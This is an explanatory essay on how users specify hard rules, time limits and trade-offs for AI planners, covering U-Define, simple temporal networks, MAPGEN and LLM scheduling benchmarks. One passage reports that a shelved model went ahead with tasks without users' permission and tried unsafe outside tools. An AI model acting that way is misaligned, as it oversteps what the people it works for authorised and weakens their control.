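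In *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, Singh, Miller and Reid (2021) asked 24 people to correct plans for a team of surveillance drones. Each participant received new information that the planner's model could not represent, such as fog over part of the map, and wrote instructions to work around it. The researchers encoded the instructions as preferences. The plans scored 10% better on average, but the average planning time rose from 0.57 to 55.2 seconds. Singh and colleagues explain that preferences add work without reducing the number of plans to search. Nearly all of the increase came from one of the six tasks, which averaged 318 seconds. They attribute that delay to a limitation of the planner they used. The other five tasks averaged under three seconds.

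In the fog task, many participants planned by hand to photograph a target from a particular square. Their written instructions only ruled out squares, so the planner could find a better position. Over the six tasks, participants moved from commanding particular actions to describing what they wanted. Their automated plans also increasingly differed from their manual ones, and Singh and colleagues warn that unexplained differences could make users lose trust in the planner.

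### U-Define: the user labels each rule

In both of these experiments, researchers wrote the formulas. *U-Define*, which Lee, Wang and colleagues presented in May 2026, uses language models to write them and lets the user decide how strict each rule should be. An earlier system from the group, VeriPlan, had a numerical slider for strictness, which users found hard to set. U-Define has only two labels, hard and soft.

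The user types each rule in ordinary English and labels it hard or soft. A small language model trained for the purpose translates each hard rule into a temporal logic formula. The system then translates the formula back into English, and the user either approves this translation or deletes the rule and tries again. Soft rules stay in English.

The user then asks for a plan, such as a family trip to Venice. GPT-4, the language model behind most of the system, is told to follow the rules and writes three candidate plans. It also translates each candidate into a formal model. A model checker, a program that examines every state a formal model can reach, checks the translation against the hard rules and lists any that the plan breaks. For the soft rules, a separate language-model judge gives the plan one to five stars and a written explanation. The user picks a plan, comments on it or changes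 the rules, and the system writes a new version.

U-Define handles hard rules differently from a conventional planner. It checks them after a plan exists and doesn't discard plans that break them. The user sees all three candidates, starting with the one that breaks the fewest hard rules, and even that one may not be feasible.

Lee and colleagues tested the system with 12 people recruited through university mailing lists. Each planned a family holiday, a wedding or a dinner party with four versions of the software, in random order. The full version had both hard and soft rules, and the others had only soft rules, only hard rules or neither. The researchers counted how often participants returned to fix their constraints and gave them questionnaires after each version.

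| Full version compared with | Participants' ratings | Rounds of fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of rule | Better performance, more useful, more satisfying | Fewer |
| Hard rules only | More useful, more satisfying | More |
| Soft rules only | No significant difference | Fewer |

Adding hard rules to soft ones did not significantly raise participants' ratings of the system, but it saved them some work fixing plans. Adding soft rules to hard ones made the system more useful to them, though they went through more rounds. With hard rules alone, participants had little reason to experiment, partly because each check took about three minutes. The ratings measure how well participants thought the system performed, and the study did not independently measure whether its plans were better.

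Participants judged a failure by whether they had labelled the rule hard or soft. They tolerated a missed soft rule, but six were frustrated when the system misinterpreted a hard rule or did not detect that a plan had broken one, which one participant called "a deal breaker". The star ratings impressed participants less, and another asked how a plan that broke some of the hard rules could get five stars. The judge had rated plans only on the soft rules, but five stars looks like a rating of the whole plan.

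The second study involved six professionals, including a construction superintendent with 32 years' experience, an accountant and an interior designer. Each used the system on a task from their own work, in a session of about an hour that also included interviews and questionnaires. They relied mainly on hard rules and often left the soft ones blank, because their work consisted largely of budgets, deadlines and regulations.

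U-Define could not handle many of those rules. "Paint the walls before installing the toilet" is easy to write in temporal logic, but "stay within a $3500 budget" requires arithmetic, and "permits take one month to be approved" requires a measure of duration. Checks failed more often than in the first study, which probably partly explains why the professionals rated the system's performance lower than the first group did. The study had only six participants and did not compare two versions of the software, so it is better evidence about the kinds of rules professionals need than about how much the labels help them.

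All six also struggled to recall and enter every rule. Experienced people follow many of their rules without thinking, so they may not notice that one is missing until they see a plan that breaks it.

### Similar text can mean a different rule

The U-Define paper gives the "accuracy" of its rule translator as 83.12%. This is the average similarity between the text of the system's formulas and the text of formulas the first author wrote for the same 36 rules, which participants had entered. It is not the share of rules translated correctly. The researchers measured similarity using edit distance, the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Lee and colleagues do not count how many of the system's 36 formulas had the right meaning, and they caution that their own versions are not necessarily the correct ones.

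One participant's rule was that the cook must get at least one snack during the cooking. Its formula should have been

F(cooking_active & snack_given)

but the system produced

F(snack_given)

The condition "during cooking" has disappeared. A plan now passes if it gives the cook a biscuit after the washing-up or the day before. The translator left out logical connectives in four of the 36 formulas.

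Edit distance does not separate such errors well from less serious ones. If we divide the number of edits by the length of the longer text, the faulty snack formula is about 45% similar to the correct one. In another rule, the system called an action "pack_long_sleeve_shirts_for_air_conditioned_spaces" when "pack_long_sleeve_shirts" was enough. These two names are about 46% similar, although they refer to the same action. Most of the errors were mismatched names like this, and Lee and colleagues estimate that fixing them would raise the score to 94.32%. These errors still matter because the checker must match the names with the actions in the plan, but software can repair them more easily than a missing condition.

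A small error in the text can also have a large effect. The dispatcher's ban on the school is G ¬school. Deleting the ¬ gives G school, which requires the drone to hover over the school for the whole flight. Lee and colleagues found no errors of this kind, but one would barely lower the similarity score of a longer rule.

Translating the formula back into English gives the user a chance to catch mistakes. She would surely notice "always stay over the school", but "the cook gets at least one snack" is harder to catch because it matches most of what she wrote and the mistake is an omission.

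The result also depends on a second translation, because the model checker checks GPT-4's formal version of the plan rather than the plan itself. On three plans with 55 steps in total, GPT-4's version was 97.4% similar to a human one, but it recorded a step for dicing tomatoes as mixing. Because of such errors, a plan that breaks the user's rule can pass even if the checker always evaluates its formulas correctly.

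### When the rules cannot all hold

Suppose the dispatcher adds two hard constraints to the ban on the school. The flight must take no more than 25 minutes, and the drone must pass over no more than 350 people. None of her four routes meets all three:

| If she relaxes | She can fly |
|---|---|
| The time limit, to 30 minutes | Q |
| The limit on people, to 900 | P |
| The ban on the school | S |

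Any two of the constraints can be met together, so none of them is the mistake. A planner can find the conflict and list the ways to resolve it, but the right choice depends on why she set each limit, and she may have given the planner only the numbers.

The US Air Force faced this problem when it scheduled communication with its satellites. In *Trading Places*, Barbulescu, Howe and colleagues describe the task as oversubscribed, meaning that resources are too limited to meet every request and the scheduler has to drop some. Howe and other colleagues built a scheduler for the network that recommended plans even when none could meet all the constraints. Clare and colleagues write that the user chose the plan that seemed best despite its violations, then changed it to correct mistakes and make room for emergencies.

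Howe's group left this choice to the user because they doubted that anyone could write down a person's whole objective in advance. People's judgements probably do not combine in a simple way, and some relevant information never reaches the software. For example, a dispatcher might know that the time limit can move because the clinic has just called to say it can wait another ten minutes.

People can decide before a conflict arises which rules a planner may break. Guo and colleagues have the operator label some rules as soft, which suits a robot that cannot stop to ask. Kim and colleagues made every strategy a preference, so their planner could drop any that was too burdensome to follow. The risk in both cases is that whoever chose the label did not foresee the conflict it would be used to resolve.

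U-Define ranks infeasible plans by how many hard rules they break, which treats all the rules as equally important. A plan with no life jackets for the children would rank above one with late appetisers and no museum visit, if the user had labelled all three requirements hard. U-Define also lists the broken rules, and that list is safer to act on than the ranking.

Only someone with the authority to relax a constraint should do so. The dispatcher can extend her own time limit, but if the ban on the school comes from aviation law or an agreement with the parents, she cannot waive it, even if the software offers that option. If the planner recorded who set each constraint, it could offer her only the changes she is entitled to make and refer the others to someone else. Clare and colleagues also mention "what if" tools that let an operator relax a constraint and see how the schedule changes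 before committing.

### Misunderstanding a limit and exceeding it

A drone might cross the school playground because its planner's rule for "the school" covered only the main building. In the second U-Define study, the system interpreted "one year" as twelve months when a university programme manager meant the nine months of an academic year. Restating the rule with its boundaries gives the person a chance to correct such errors.

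A planner can also have the right rule and act against it. Clearer wording does not prevent this, so the dispatcher needs a safeguard outside the planner, such as a separate controller that blocks any command to enter the airspace. She also needs to know whether the planner misunderstood the rule or recorded it correctly and violated it, which she cannot determine from the flight path alone. If the planner's own record of the rule includes the playground, a misunderstanding is less likely.

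According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found problems with "scope authorization", among other faults. The model reportedly went ahead with tasks without asking users' permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. This finding does not show whether the model disregarded a limit or failed to recognise that there was one.

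OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model follows the user's directions more closely when it makes slides, documents and spreadsheets. That claim is about the content of the work, and a model could improve there while still doing things nobody authorised.

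## Deadlines, durations and other time limits

"By 10:00" is also a hard constraint, but to check it, a planner needs a time for each event in the delivery as well as a map. So far the dispatcher has given only the deadline. Suppose she supplies the other times this morning. The blood may leave the cold store no earlier than 9:10. Loading takes 10 to 15 minutes, and the drone takes off as soon as loading ends. The blood must arrive by 10:00 and may spend at most 45 minutes out of the store.

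People tend to blur different kinds of time limit in everyday speech. "45 minutes" could be how long a flight takes, how long blood keeps outside a fridge, or how long someone is prepared to wait for an answer.

| Kind of limit | For this delivery | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest time | Blood leaves the store no earlier than 9:10 | One event, against the clock |
| Deadline | Blood arrives by 10:00 | One event, against the clock |
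| Duration | Loading takes 10 to 15 minutes | The start and end of one activity |
| Required order | Take-off comes after the blood leaves the store | Which event is first, by any margin |
| Maximum gap | At most 45 minutes out of the store | Two events, whatever happens between them |
| Planning time | A route within one minute of the request | The planner, not the drone |

Starting earlier helps the drone meet a deadline, but it doesn't help with a maximum gap, because the blood then leaves the store earlier too. The temporal-logic operators can express a required order because it involves no minutes, but they cannot express the 45 minutes.

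### Checking the limits together

Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, set out a way to check limits like these against each other. They treat each event as a point in time. The delivery has three: S, when the blood leaves the store; T, when the drone takes off; and A, when it arrives. A fourth point, Z, stands for 9:00, so that clock times can also be differences between two points. Every limit then takes the form

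Xⱼ − Xᵢ ≤ c

where Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the times of two events and c is a number of minutes. A minimum has to be turned round first: "at least 10 minutes of loading" is T − S ≥ 10, which is the same as S − T ≤ −10. A set of limits in this form is a simple temporal network. For route R, which takes 40 minutes, it contains:

- Z − S ≤ −10 (the blood leaves no earlier than 9:10)
- T − S ≤ 15 and S − T ≤ −10 (loading)
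- A − T ≤ 40 and T − A ≤ −40 (the flight)
- A − Z ≤ 60 (arrival by 10:00)
- A − S ≤ 45 (time out of the store)

The planner can draw each inequality as an arrow from Xᵢ to Xⱼ with length c. Following one arrow after another adds up the limits. If the arrows lead back to the starting event, all the times cancel, and what remains is a limit on the difference between an event and itself, which is zero. A loop whose lengths add up to less than zero, a negative cycle, is therefore proof that the limits conflict. Route R has one:

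- A − S ≤ 45
- S − T ≤ −10
- T − A ≤ −40

The left-hand sides add up to 0, and the right-hand sides add up to 45 − 10 − 40 = −5. Since 0 is not less than or equal to −5, the constraints cannot all be met. Loading and flying take at least 50 minutes, but the dispatcher has allowed 45.

Conversely, if a network has no negative cycle, at least one schedule meets all the limits. Dechter and colleagues give a proof of this, which they credit to earlier researchers. The time their method takes to check a network grows with the cube of the number of events, which is fast enough for large plans.

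The cycle shows the dispatcher which constraints conflict. Neither 9:10 nor 10:00 appears in it, so extending the deadline to 11:00 would not make route R feasible. She would have to load faster, allow the blood more time out of the store or choose another route.

Route Q takes 30 minutes and has no negative cycle. The same calculation gives the earliest and latest possible time for each event:

| Event on route Q | Earliest | Latest |
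|---|---|---|
| Blood leaves the store | 9:10 | 9:20 |
| Take-off | 9:20 | 9:30 |
| Arrival | 9:50 | 10:00 |

Each column is a workable schedule, but she cannot freely combine times from different columns. If the blood left at 9:10 for a 9:30 take-off, loading would take 20 minutes. Once she fixes one time, the planner has to narrow the ranges for the others. Dechter and colleagues prove that it can always complete the schedule this way without revising earlier choices.

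Choices between alternatives make the problem harder. "Fly P, Q or R" means the flight takes 20, 30 or 40 minutes, and the planner has to check a separate network for each. Three networks are easy to check, but ten three-way choices would give 59,049. With such choices the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A planner can avoid much of the work by abandoning a combination as soon as part of it produces a negative cycle.

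### Forgotten and misread limits

Suppose the dispatcher forgets to state the 45-minute limit. Route R now passes the check, with exactly one possible schedule. The blood leaves the store at 9:10, loading takes exactly 10 minutes, and the drone takes off at 9:20 and lands at 10:00. R also passes over the fewest people, so a planner that takes this into account may well choose it. The blood arrives on time but has been out of the store for 50 minutes, and none of the stated limits triggers a warning. Checking for negative cycles only tests whether the stated limits are compatible, so it cannot detect a missing one.

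A planner can also attach a limit to the wrong event. If it treats "by 10:00" as the latest take-off time, it may accept a schedule in which the blood leaves the store at 9:50, and the drone takes off at 10:00 and follows route Q to the clinic, arriving at 10:30. The blood is out of the store for only 40 minutes and the schedule meets every limit in the problem definition, but the delivery is half an hour late.

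This mistake could go unnoticed for weeks. If the planner always schedules things as early as it can, the drone will reach the clinic by 9:50 under either reading. The difference appears only when something delays the start. The dispatcher could find the mistake sooner by asking for the latest schedule the planner would allow, since a 10:30 arrival would be easy to notice.

### Durations that nobody controls

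"Loading takes 10 to 15 minutes" could mean that the planner may choose any duration in that range. It could also mean that the duration depends on the loading crew and nobody knows it beforehand. A simple temporal network does not distinguish the two. It is consistent if at least one combination of times works, even if the planner cannot make that combination happen.

Suppose wind can lengthen Q's flight from 30 minutes to as much as 33, and the planner controls neither the flight time nor the loading time. The network is still consistent, because 10 minutes of loading and 30 of flying add up to 40, which is within the 45-minute limit. But in the worst case the trip takes 15 + 33 = 48 minutes. Leaving the store earlier or later doesn't shorten the trip, so no schedule on route Q can guarantee the limit. The deadline can still be guaranteed, because blood that leaves the store at 9:10 arrives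 by 9:58 at the latest.

The usual precaution is to plan for the worst. Lecture slides on planning for rovers from NASA's Ames Research Center (2013) list this as "conservative planning", which means assuming that actions will take longer, obstacles will be bigger and the battery will be emptier than expected. For the dispatcher, this rules out Q and leaves P, whose worst case is 15 + 20 = 35 minutes. The drone then passes over 900 people every morning, even when Q would have been quick enough. If all loading times from 10 to 15 minutes and all flight times from 30 to 33 were equally likely, and the two were unrelated, Q would break the limit about 30% of the time.

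The dispatcher has better options if she can tell the planner more. If the crew can promise to finish loading within 12 minutes, Q is safe, since 12 + 33 = 45. Alternatively, the planner could choose the route after loading, flying Q if loading took 12 minutes or less and P if it took longer. This policy never breaks the limit, but the planner can use it only if it has been told that the loading time will be available before it must choose a route. The dispatcher therefore has to specify which durations the planner can set, which it can only observe, and when it can observe them.

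### When late is better than never

Most early planners could treat a goal and its deadline only as pass or fail. Haddawy and Hanks (1998) reviewed papers from three 1990s planning conferences in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*. They found that in 55 of the 67 papers with a clearly defined planning algorithm, a plan succeeded if the goal held at the end and failed otherwise.

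They propose giving partial credit instead, both for doing part of the job and for doing it late. In their simplest formula, the value of an outcome is

U = the sum over all times t of kₜ · u(aₜ)

where aₜ is what the plan achieves at time t, u is how much that is worth, and kₜ is how much it counts at that time. After a point they call the horizon, k is zero and further effort is pointless. The dispatcher might set k like this, scaled so that a full delivery on time is worth 1:

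| Arrival | Value of the full delivery |
|---|---|
| By 10:00 | 1.0 |
| 10:05 | 0.8 |
| 10:10 | 0.4 |
| 10:15 | 0.1 |
| 10:20 or later | 0 |

If the delivery consists of four bags and each is worth a quarter of the total, delivering two bags at 10:00 scores 0.5, delivering all four at 10:05 scores 0.8, and delivering all four at 10:10 scores 0.4. The planner should therefore wait for the last two bags if that delays the delivery by five minutes, but not if it delays it by ten.

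The curve also changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose one plan is certain to arrive at 10:05 and another has an even chance of arriving at 10:00 or 10:10. The certain plan is worth 0.8 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Under a strict deadline the certain plan is worth nothing, so a planner that maximises the chance of success will gamble. Haddawy and Hanks showed in earlier work that maximising the chance of success is the right policy in general only for someone who sees just two grades of outcome.

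Someone has to decide how much each arrival time is worth, and Haddawy and Hanks suggest asking about gambles. The dispatcher could compare a certain arrival at 10:05 with a gamble between arriving on time, which is worth 1, and arriving too late to be of any use, which is worth 0. If she would accept either when the chance of being on time is 80%, then arriving at 10:05 is worth 0.8. She would have to answer this question for several arrival times, and the planner could fit a curve through her answers.

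The formula, like the fixed points for blood and insulin, assumes that the value of one goal does not depend on whether the plan meets the others. When it does depend on them, as when a truck must be both fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m., Haddawy and Hanks combine the goals into one that gives no credit if only one task is done. The dispatcher's instruction to "keep the blood cold throughout the flight" needs another kind of goal, which they call a maintenance goal and score by how long the condition holds.

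They use "deadline" to mean the earliest moment at which meeting the goal has value, and they warn in a footnote that this is not the usual sense. In one of their examples, a warehouse wants tomatoes with a "deadline" of 8 a.m. Deliveries keep their full value until noon and have none after midnight. If a dispatcher and an engineer both wrote "deadline: 10:00", the dispatcher could mean the latest useful delivery time and the engineer the earliest.

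### Scheduling the Mars rovers

Scientists on NASA's Mars Exploration Rover mission often wanted soft limits, but their software mostly accepted only hard ones. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes the planner that helped staff write new instructions each day for Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004. The scientists asked for more observations than a rover could make, to avoid wasting its time or energy. A member of staff called the Tactical Activity Planner then used MAPGEN to turn the requests into a plan. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* reports that staff were still using MAPGEN after more than two years of operations.

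Each plan was based on a simple temporal network. Some of its limits came from standing rules for operating the rover safely. Others came from the day's science, such as a request for atmospheric measurements at least 30 minutes apart, and staff entered these in a separate constraint editor. The planner added more limits itself. For example, a rover must not move its arm while it drives, so the planner had to schedule one before the other.

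The network made plans easy to adjust by hand. When a user dragged an activity along the timeline, MAPGEN kept it within the permitted range and shifted other activities as needed. In a "super-move", it temporarily dropped its own decisions about the order of activities, so the user could put the driving before the arm work.

The scientists could not express all their preferences in MAPGEN. They could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but not ask for it to be as close to 12:00 as possible. They could ask for three pictures of the atmosphere at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but not for the widest spacing available. They could suggest an approximate time for an activity, which the planner would stay near if it could. For anything more complicated, they had to tighten and loosen hard limits until the plan looked right, which Bresina and colleagues call too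 time-consuming and too primitive. A tightened limit also misrepresents what the scientist wants, since a window from 11:30 to 12:30 rules out a reading at 13:00 that she would gladly have accepted.

The developers later extended the constraint editor to accept preferences about times and gaps. In *Using Qualitative Preferences to Guide Schedule Optimization*, Wells (2023) instead lets people compare schedules "all else equal", on the grounds that purely numerical priorities are hard to interpret.

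Users also found it hard to learn why the planner had refused something. MAPGEN could show a minimal set of conflicting limits. For route R, that set has three members. On Mars it could have hundreds, because each activity consisted of many smaller ones and the chain of limits ran through the planner's own decisions about order. Staff found these explanations useful when editing the science limits, where the chains were shorter, but only the developers used them when building plans. Bresina and colleagues could typically shorten an explanation to about a tenth of its length by merging steps the user already knew, though that may still leave dozens of steps.

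MAPGEN had a "plan all" command that built a plan with nearly as many observations as possible, but staff rarely used it. The Tactical Activity Planner had to defend each plan at an approval meeting, and a plan the software had built all at once was hard to explain. Such a plan also did not reflect preferences that nobody had been able to enter. Users preferred to add a few observations at a time, so that they understood the plan as it grew and had a complete plan to show if time ran out.

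All this comes from the people who built MAPGEN, who don't report how often staff used each command or any comparison with another system. Their list of its shortcomings is still more convincing than a list of its strengths would be, because they had good reason to defend it.

### Timed plans from language models

A chatbot would let a scientist type "as near to noon as possible", but it would still have to combine that with every other limit. In *TCP*, Ding, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this by writing 600 conversations in which two people discuss a project with three tasks. The speakers mention how long each task takes, which must come first, when they are free, what breaks they need and, in some conversations, which time zone they work in. The model has to find the best schedule.

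Guessing at random gets 9% right. GPT-4.1 got 10% when it answered directly and 58% when it reasoned step by step. The best model in the main comparison, o4-mini, got 81%. Five people with unlimited time each answered ten problems, and all their answers matched the answer key. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better on problems of this size.

Models still did poorly on larger problems in 2026. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 scheduling problems in plain English, about factory machines, building projects, nurses' shifts and university courses. Many of the problems had hundreds of constraints. The models had to write out a full schedule without a solver or any other tool. GPT-5.5 produced a feasible schedule for 56% of the problems, and the average across the models was 15%. GPT-5.5 solved all of the harder factory problems but only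 4% of the hardest project problems.

Sharma and Sharma also rewrote the same problems with different names, phrasing and order. Of these changes, reordering the constraints had the clearest effect on how many of them some models broke. A simple temporal network gives the same answer whatever order the limits are in. This is a good reason to use the language model only to formalize the limits and have a solver work out the timetable, as in *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026). The formalized limits can still be wrong, as with the 10:00 take-off.

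Models can also fail when carrying out a timed plan. *Words to World* (2026) put current models in charge of a simulated home that changed while they worked. In some tasks, the model had to let an appliance run for a set time, check the result, or cancel a scheduled action that had become unsafe. Claude Opus 5, working through the Claude Code software, met all the timing requirements in 10 of 15 tasks, and two OpenAI models working through Codex each did so in 8. The gap between them means little with so few tasks, but every system failed at least a third of the time. In some of the failures under other software, the model never set up an action that it needed to perform later.

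### How long the planner may spend

Planning itself takes time, which counts against the deadline. On route Q the blood must leave the store by 9:20, so a plan that is ready at 9:25 is useless. Route R without the 45-minute limit would leave even less time for planning, because its only schedule starts at 9:10. The dispatcher therefore needs to set a time limit on planning and say what should happen if the planner exceeds it. She might want the blood to go by van, or the drone to fly the last route that worked.

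The dispatcher also needs to know why the planner stopped. MAPGEN had to return control to its users quickly, so it limited the effort it spent on each activity, with higher limits for higher-priority activities. When it reached the limit for an activity, it left that activity out of the plan. A negative cycle proves that no schedule exists, but one may still exist when the planner runs out of time. If the planner reports "no route found" in both cases, the dispatcher may give up on a delivery that another minute of searching would have saved.

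A time limit can also discard the most valuable answers. In *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 decided whether to accept or reject samples in a simulated laboratory, and the system automatically rejected a sample if the answer came late. Without a deadline, letting the model reason before it answered cut the average loss from bad decisions by 79%. The researchers then applied a 2.1-second deadline to 1,200 new decisions. Reasoned answers that arrived in time were worth about 0.05 points more than automatic rejection, on a scale where accepting a certainly good sample is worth one point more than rejecting it. Late answers would have been worth about 0.25 points more, and the longest answers, all of which were late, would have been worth 0.53 points more.

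Measuring a planner's quality and speed separately overestimates its performance under a deadline if its late answers are better than its punctual ones. If half of the answers arrive on time and the average answer is worth 0.2, the planner seems to deliver 0.1 per decision. But if the punctual answers are worth 0.05 and the late ones 0.35, it delivers only 0.025. Barazandeh and colleagues confirmed the overestimate in a second run with 300 decisions. They did not detect an effect of the deadline with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which decided well without much reasoning. The laboratory was artificial and the deadline very short, so the figures are weak evidence about drone routes, but a dispatcher should test the planner with the time limit switched on.

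She should also test it on a busy morning. In another experiment, the researchers ran a small model on a single processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79% to 1%.

Language models can't reliably predict how long they will need for a task. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) gave models pairs of tasks in which the harder-looking one was not necessarily slower, and asked which would take them longer. The models did no better than chance, and sometimes worse. Separate software should track the time and start the planned action when the time limit is reached.

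## Expressing trade-offs with a weighted utility function

Hard constraints and time limits determine which routes the planner may use, but not which of them it should prefer. Suppose the dispatcher's next delivery is routine, with the blood in a cool box and a clinic that will accept it any time before noon. Routes P, Q and R are then all feasible. P takes 20 minutes and passes over 900 people, Q takes 30 minutes and passes over 300, and R takes 40 minutes and passes over 100. To choose among them, the planner needs a figure for how many more people the drone may pass over for each minute it saves.

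A common way to supply this information is an additive utility function, which scores each attribute separately and adds up the weighted scores:

U = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the plan's level on attribute i, such as 30 minutes of flight. The function vᵢ turns that level into a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), which puts minutes and people on the same scale. The weight wᵢ sets how much that score counts, and the weights add up to 1. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the UK's Government Analysis Function, describes this as the standard form for choosing between options when objectives conflict.

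For a flight of t minutes over n people, the simplest scores follow straight lines:

- time score = (40 − t)/20
- people score = (900 − n)/800

If time has weight w and people have weight 1 − w, the three routes come out like this:

| Route | Time score | People score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | w |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25w |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |

The planner chooses R when w is below 1/3, Q when it is between 1/3 and 0.6, and P when it is above 0.6. The dispatcher doesn't need to know her exact value of w, because 0.35 and 0.55 lead to the same flight.

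As the guide explains, only the differences between total utilities are meaningful, not their ratios. At equal weights Q scores 0.625 and P scores 0.5, but that does not make Q 25% better. Zero only marks the worst level on the scale, so R's time score of 0 doesn't mean that a 40-minute flight is worthless.

The guide also notes that such a function describes preferences between guaranteed outcomes and leaves out attitudes to risk. If the wind gives a route an even chance of taking 20 or 40 minutes, a planner that averages the scores will rate it the same as a route that always takes 30 minutes, but the dispatcher may much prefer to know when the drone will land. The dispatcher's answers to Haddawy and Hanks's questions about gambles would reveal this preference, unlike answers about flights with known durations.

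### When the answer is "it depends"

Adding up scores is valid only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that the trade-off between any two of them does not depend on the level of any other.

Fixed weights can fail when one factor changes how much another matters. If the blood is in a cool box, the dispatcher might accept a route over 30 more people to save a minute. Without the box, the blood is warming up, so she might accept 100 more. No single set of weights on time, people and cool box can represent both trade-offs.

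According to the Government Analysis Function, a person who hesitates to compare two attributes because "it depends" on another one may be indicating that the attributes are not independent, and the analyst should take this seriously. The guide recommends choosing different attributes, which is usually simpler than adopting a more complicated function. The dispatcher could replace the cool box with the temperature of the blood on arrival. The temperature score would then include much of the reason for hurrying, and the remaining value of a minute might no longer depend on the packaging. Wellman and Doyle's raincoat example called for the same change, replacing a means with the aim it serves.

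### A weight is an exchange rate

Each minute the drone saves adds w/20 to a route's utility, and each person it avoids adds (1 − w)/800. Dividing one by the other gives the number of people that a minute is worth:

40w/(1 − w)

*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) calls this a value trade-off, meaning how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another. A minute trades for 40 people at w = 0.5 and about 93 at w = 0.7.

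The exchange rate also explains the planner's choices. Flying P instead of Q saves 10 minutes and adds 600 people, or 60 people per minute. Flying Q instead of R saves 10 minutes and adds 200 people, or 20 people per minute. So Q is the best route for anyone who thinks a minute is worth between 20 and 60 people. At w = 0.7, the dispatcher has told the planner that a minute is worth 93 people, so it chooses P.

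Suppose the options also include route L, which takes 60 minutes and passes over 100 people. It is slower than R and no better in any other way. If the software extends the time scale to include L, the time score becomes (60 − t)/40, while the dispatcher leaves her weights at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Route | Utility without L | Utility with L |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Q | 0.575 | 0.750 |
| R | 0.300 | 0.650 |
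| L | – | 0.300 |

The planner now chooses Q, even though the dispatcher's preferences haven't changed and the new route is useless. A minute is a smaller fraction of the longer scale, so it counts as much as about 47 people instead of 93.

To keep the old exchange rate, she would have to raise the weight on time. The scale is twice as long, so the 0.7 doubles to 1.4. Dividing 1.4 and 0.3 by their total of 1.7 gives new weights of about 0.82 and 0.18, and P wins again.

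Deleting L before calculating the scores would also work, because R is at least as good on both attributes. But a 60-minute route over 90 people would stretch the time scale just as much, and it wouldn't be deleted because it passes over slightly fewer people than R.

A statement such as "time is 70% of what matters" is therefore incomplete without the ranges. Parnell and Trainor (2009) report that many analysts who don't know the mathematics set weights by importance alone. The UK guide calls this invalid and gives safety as an example. People may put a very high weight on safety because of its name, even if the options hardly differ in safety.

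Weights have a different meaning in the analytic hierarchy process, where each one represents an attribute's contribution to an option's total value (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026, *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*). A designer who copies weights from one method into the other may give the planner unintended exchange rates between attributes.

### Asking about swings

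Swing weighting avoids the problem by having the dispatcher compare the ranges directly. She imagines a route that is worst on every attribute, with a 40-minute flight over 900 people. She can improve only one attribute to its best level, so she chooses between cutting the flight to 20 minutes and cutting the number of people to 100.

Suppose she would rather reduce the number of people than shorten the flight. The swing in people gets 100 points, and she rates the swing in time against it. If shortening the flight is 80% as valuable to her, it gets 80 points. Dividing each score by the total of 180 gives weights of 0.56 for people and 0.44 for time. One minute then counts as much as 32 people, and the planner chooses Q.

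When L is added, the worst imaginable route takes 60 minutes, and the swing in time doubles from 20 minutes to 40. If the dispatcher answers consistently, they now give time 160 points and people 100. The weight on time rises to 0.62, but a minute still trades for 32 people, so L makes no difference.

This works only if people notice that the swing has grown. In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (1978), Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked students to weight six attributes of flats and six attributes of sites for a gas plant, taking the ranges into account. The researchers then widened or narrowed one range in each problem and asked for new weights. Of 40 revised weights from 20 students, one was correct, and only 19 moved in the right direction.

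A second experiment used only two attributes of a car, mileage and weight. The researchers told 34 students that mileage counted twice as much as weight when the cars ranged from 10 to 30 miles per gallon. They then asked what should happen to this 2:1 ratio if an invention doubled every car's mileage. By the researchers' rule, it should become 4:1. Five students gave that answer, and 24 thought nothing should change.

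The question was harder than it looks. Over 100 miles, the best of the original cars uses 6.7 gallons less than the worst, but after the invention the gap is only 3.3 gallons, so a student thinking about fuel bills had a good reason to lower the weight on mileage. That doesn't explain why most students left the weight unchanged, though, and the attributes in the first experiment had no such complication.

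Later studies found that how much people adjust their weights to an attribute's range depends on how they are asked. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods. When people rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range. Swing questions and trade-off questions both led to some adjustment, but less than the theory requires. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) also found too little adjustment with both of the methods it tested.

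In *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, Monat (2009) puts these results on one scale, where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the full adjustment. The average in Von Nitzsch and Weber's study was 0.34. Fischer's participants scored 0.12 with direct ratings, 0.62 with swing questions and 0.63 to 0.78 with trade-off questions. Swing weighting therefore reduces the error considerably but does not remove it.

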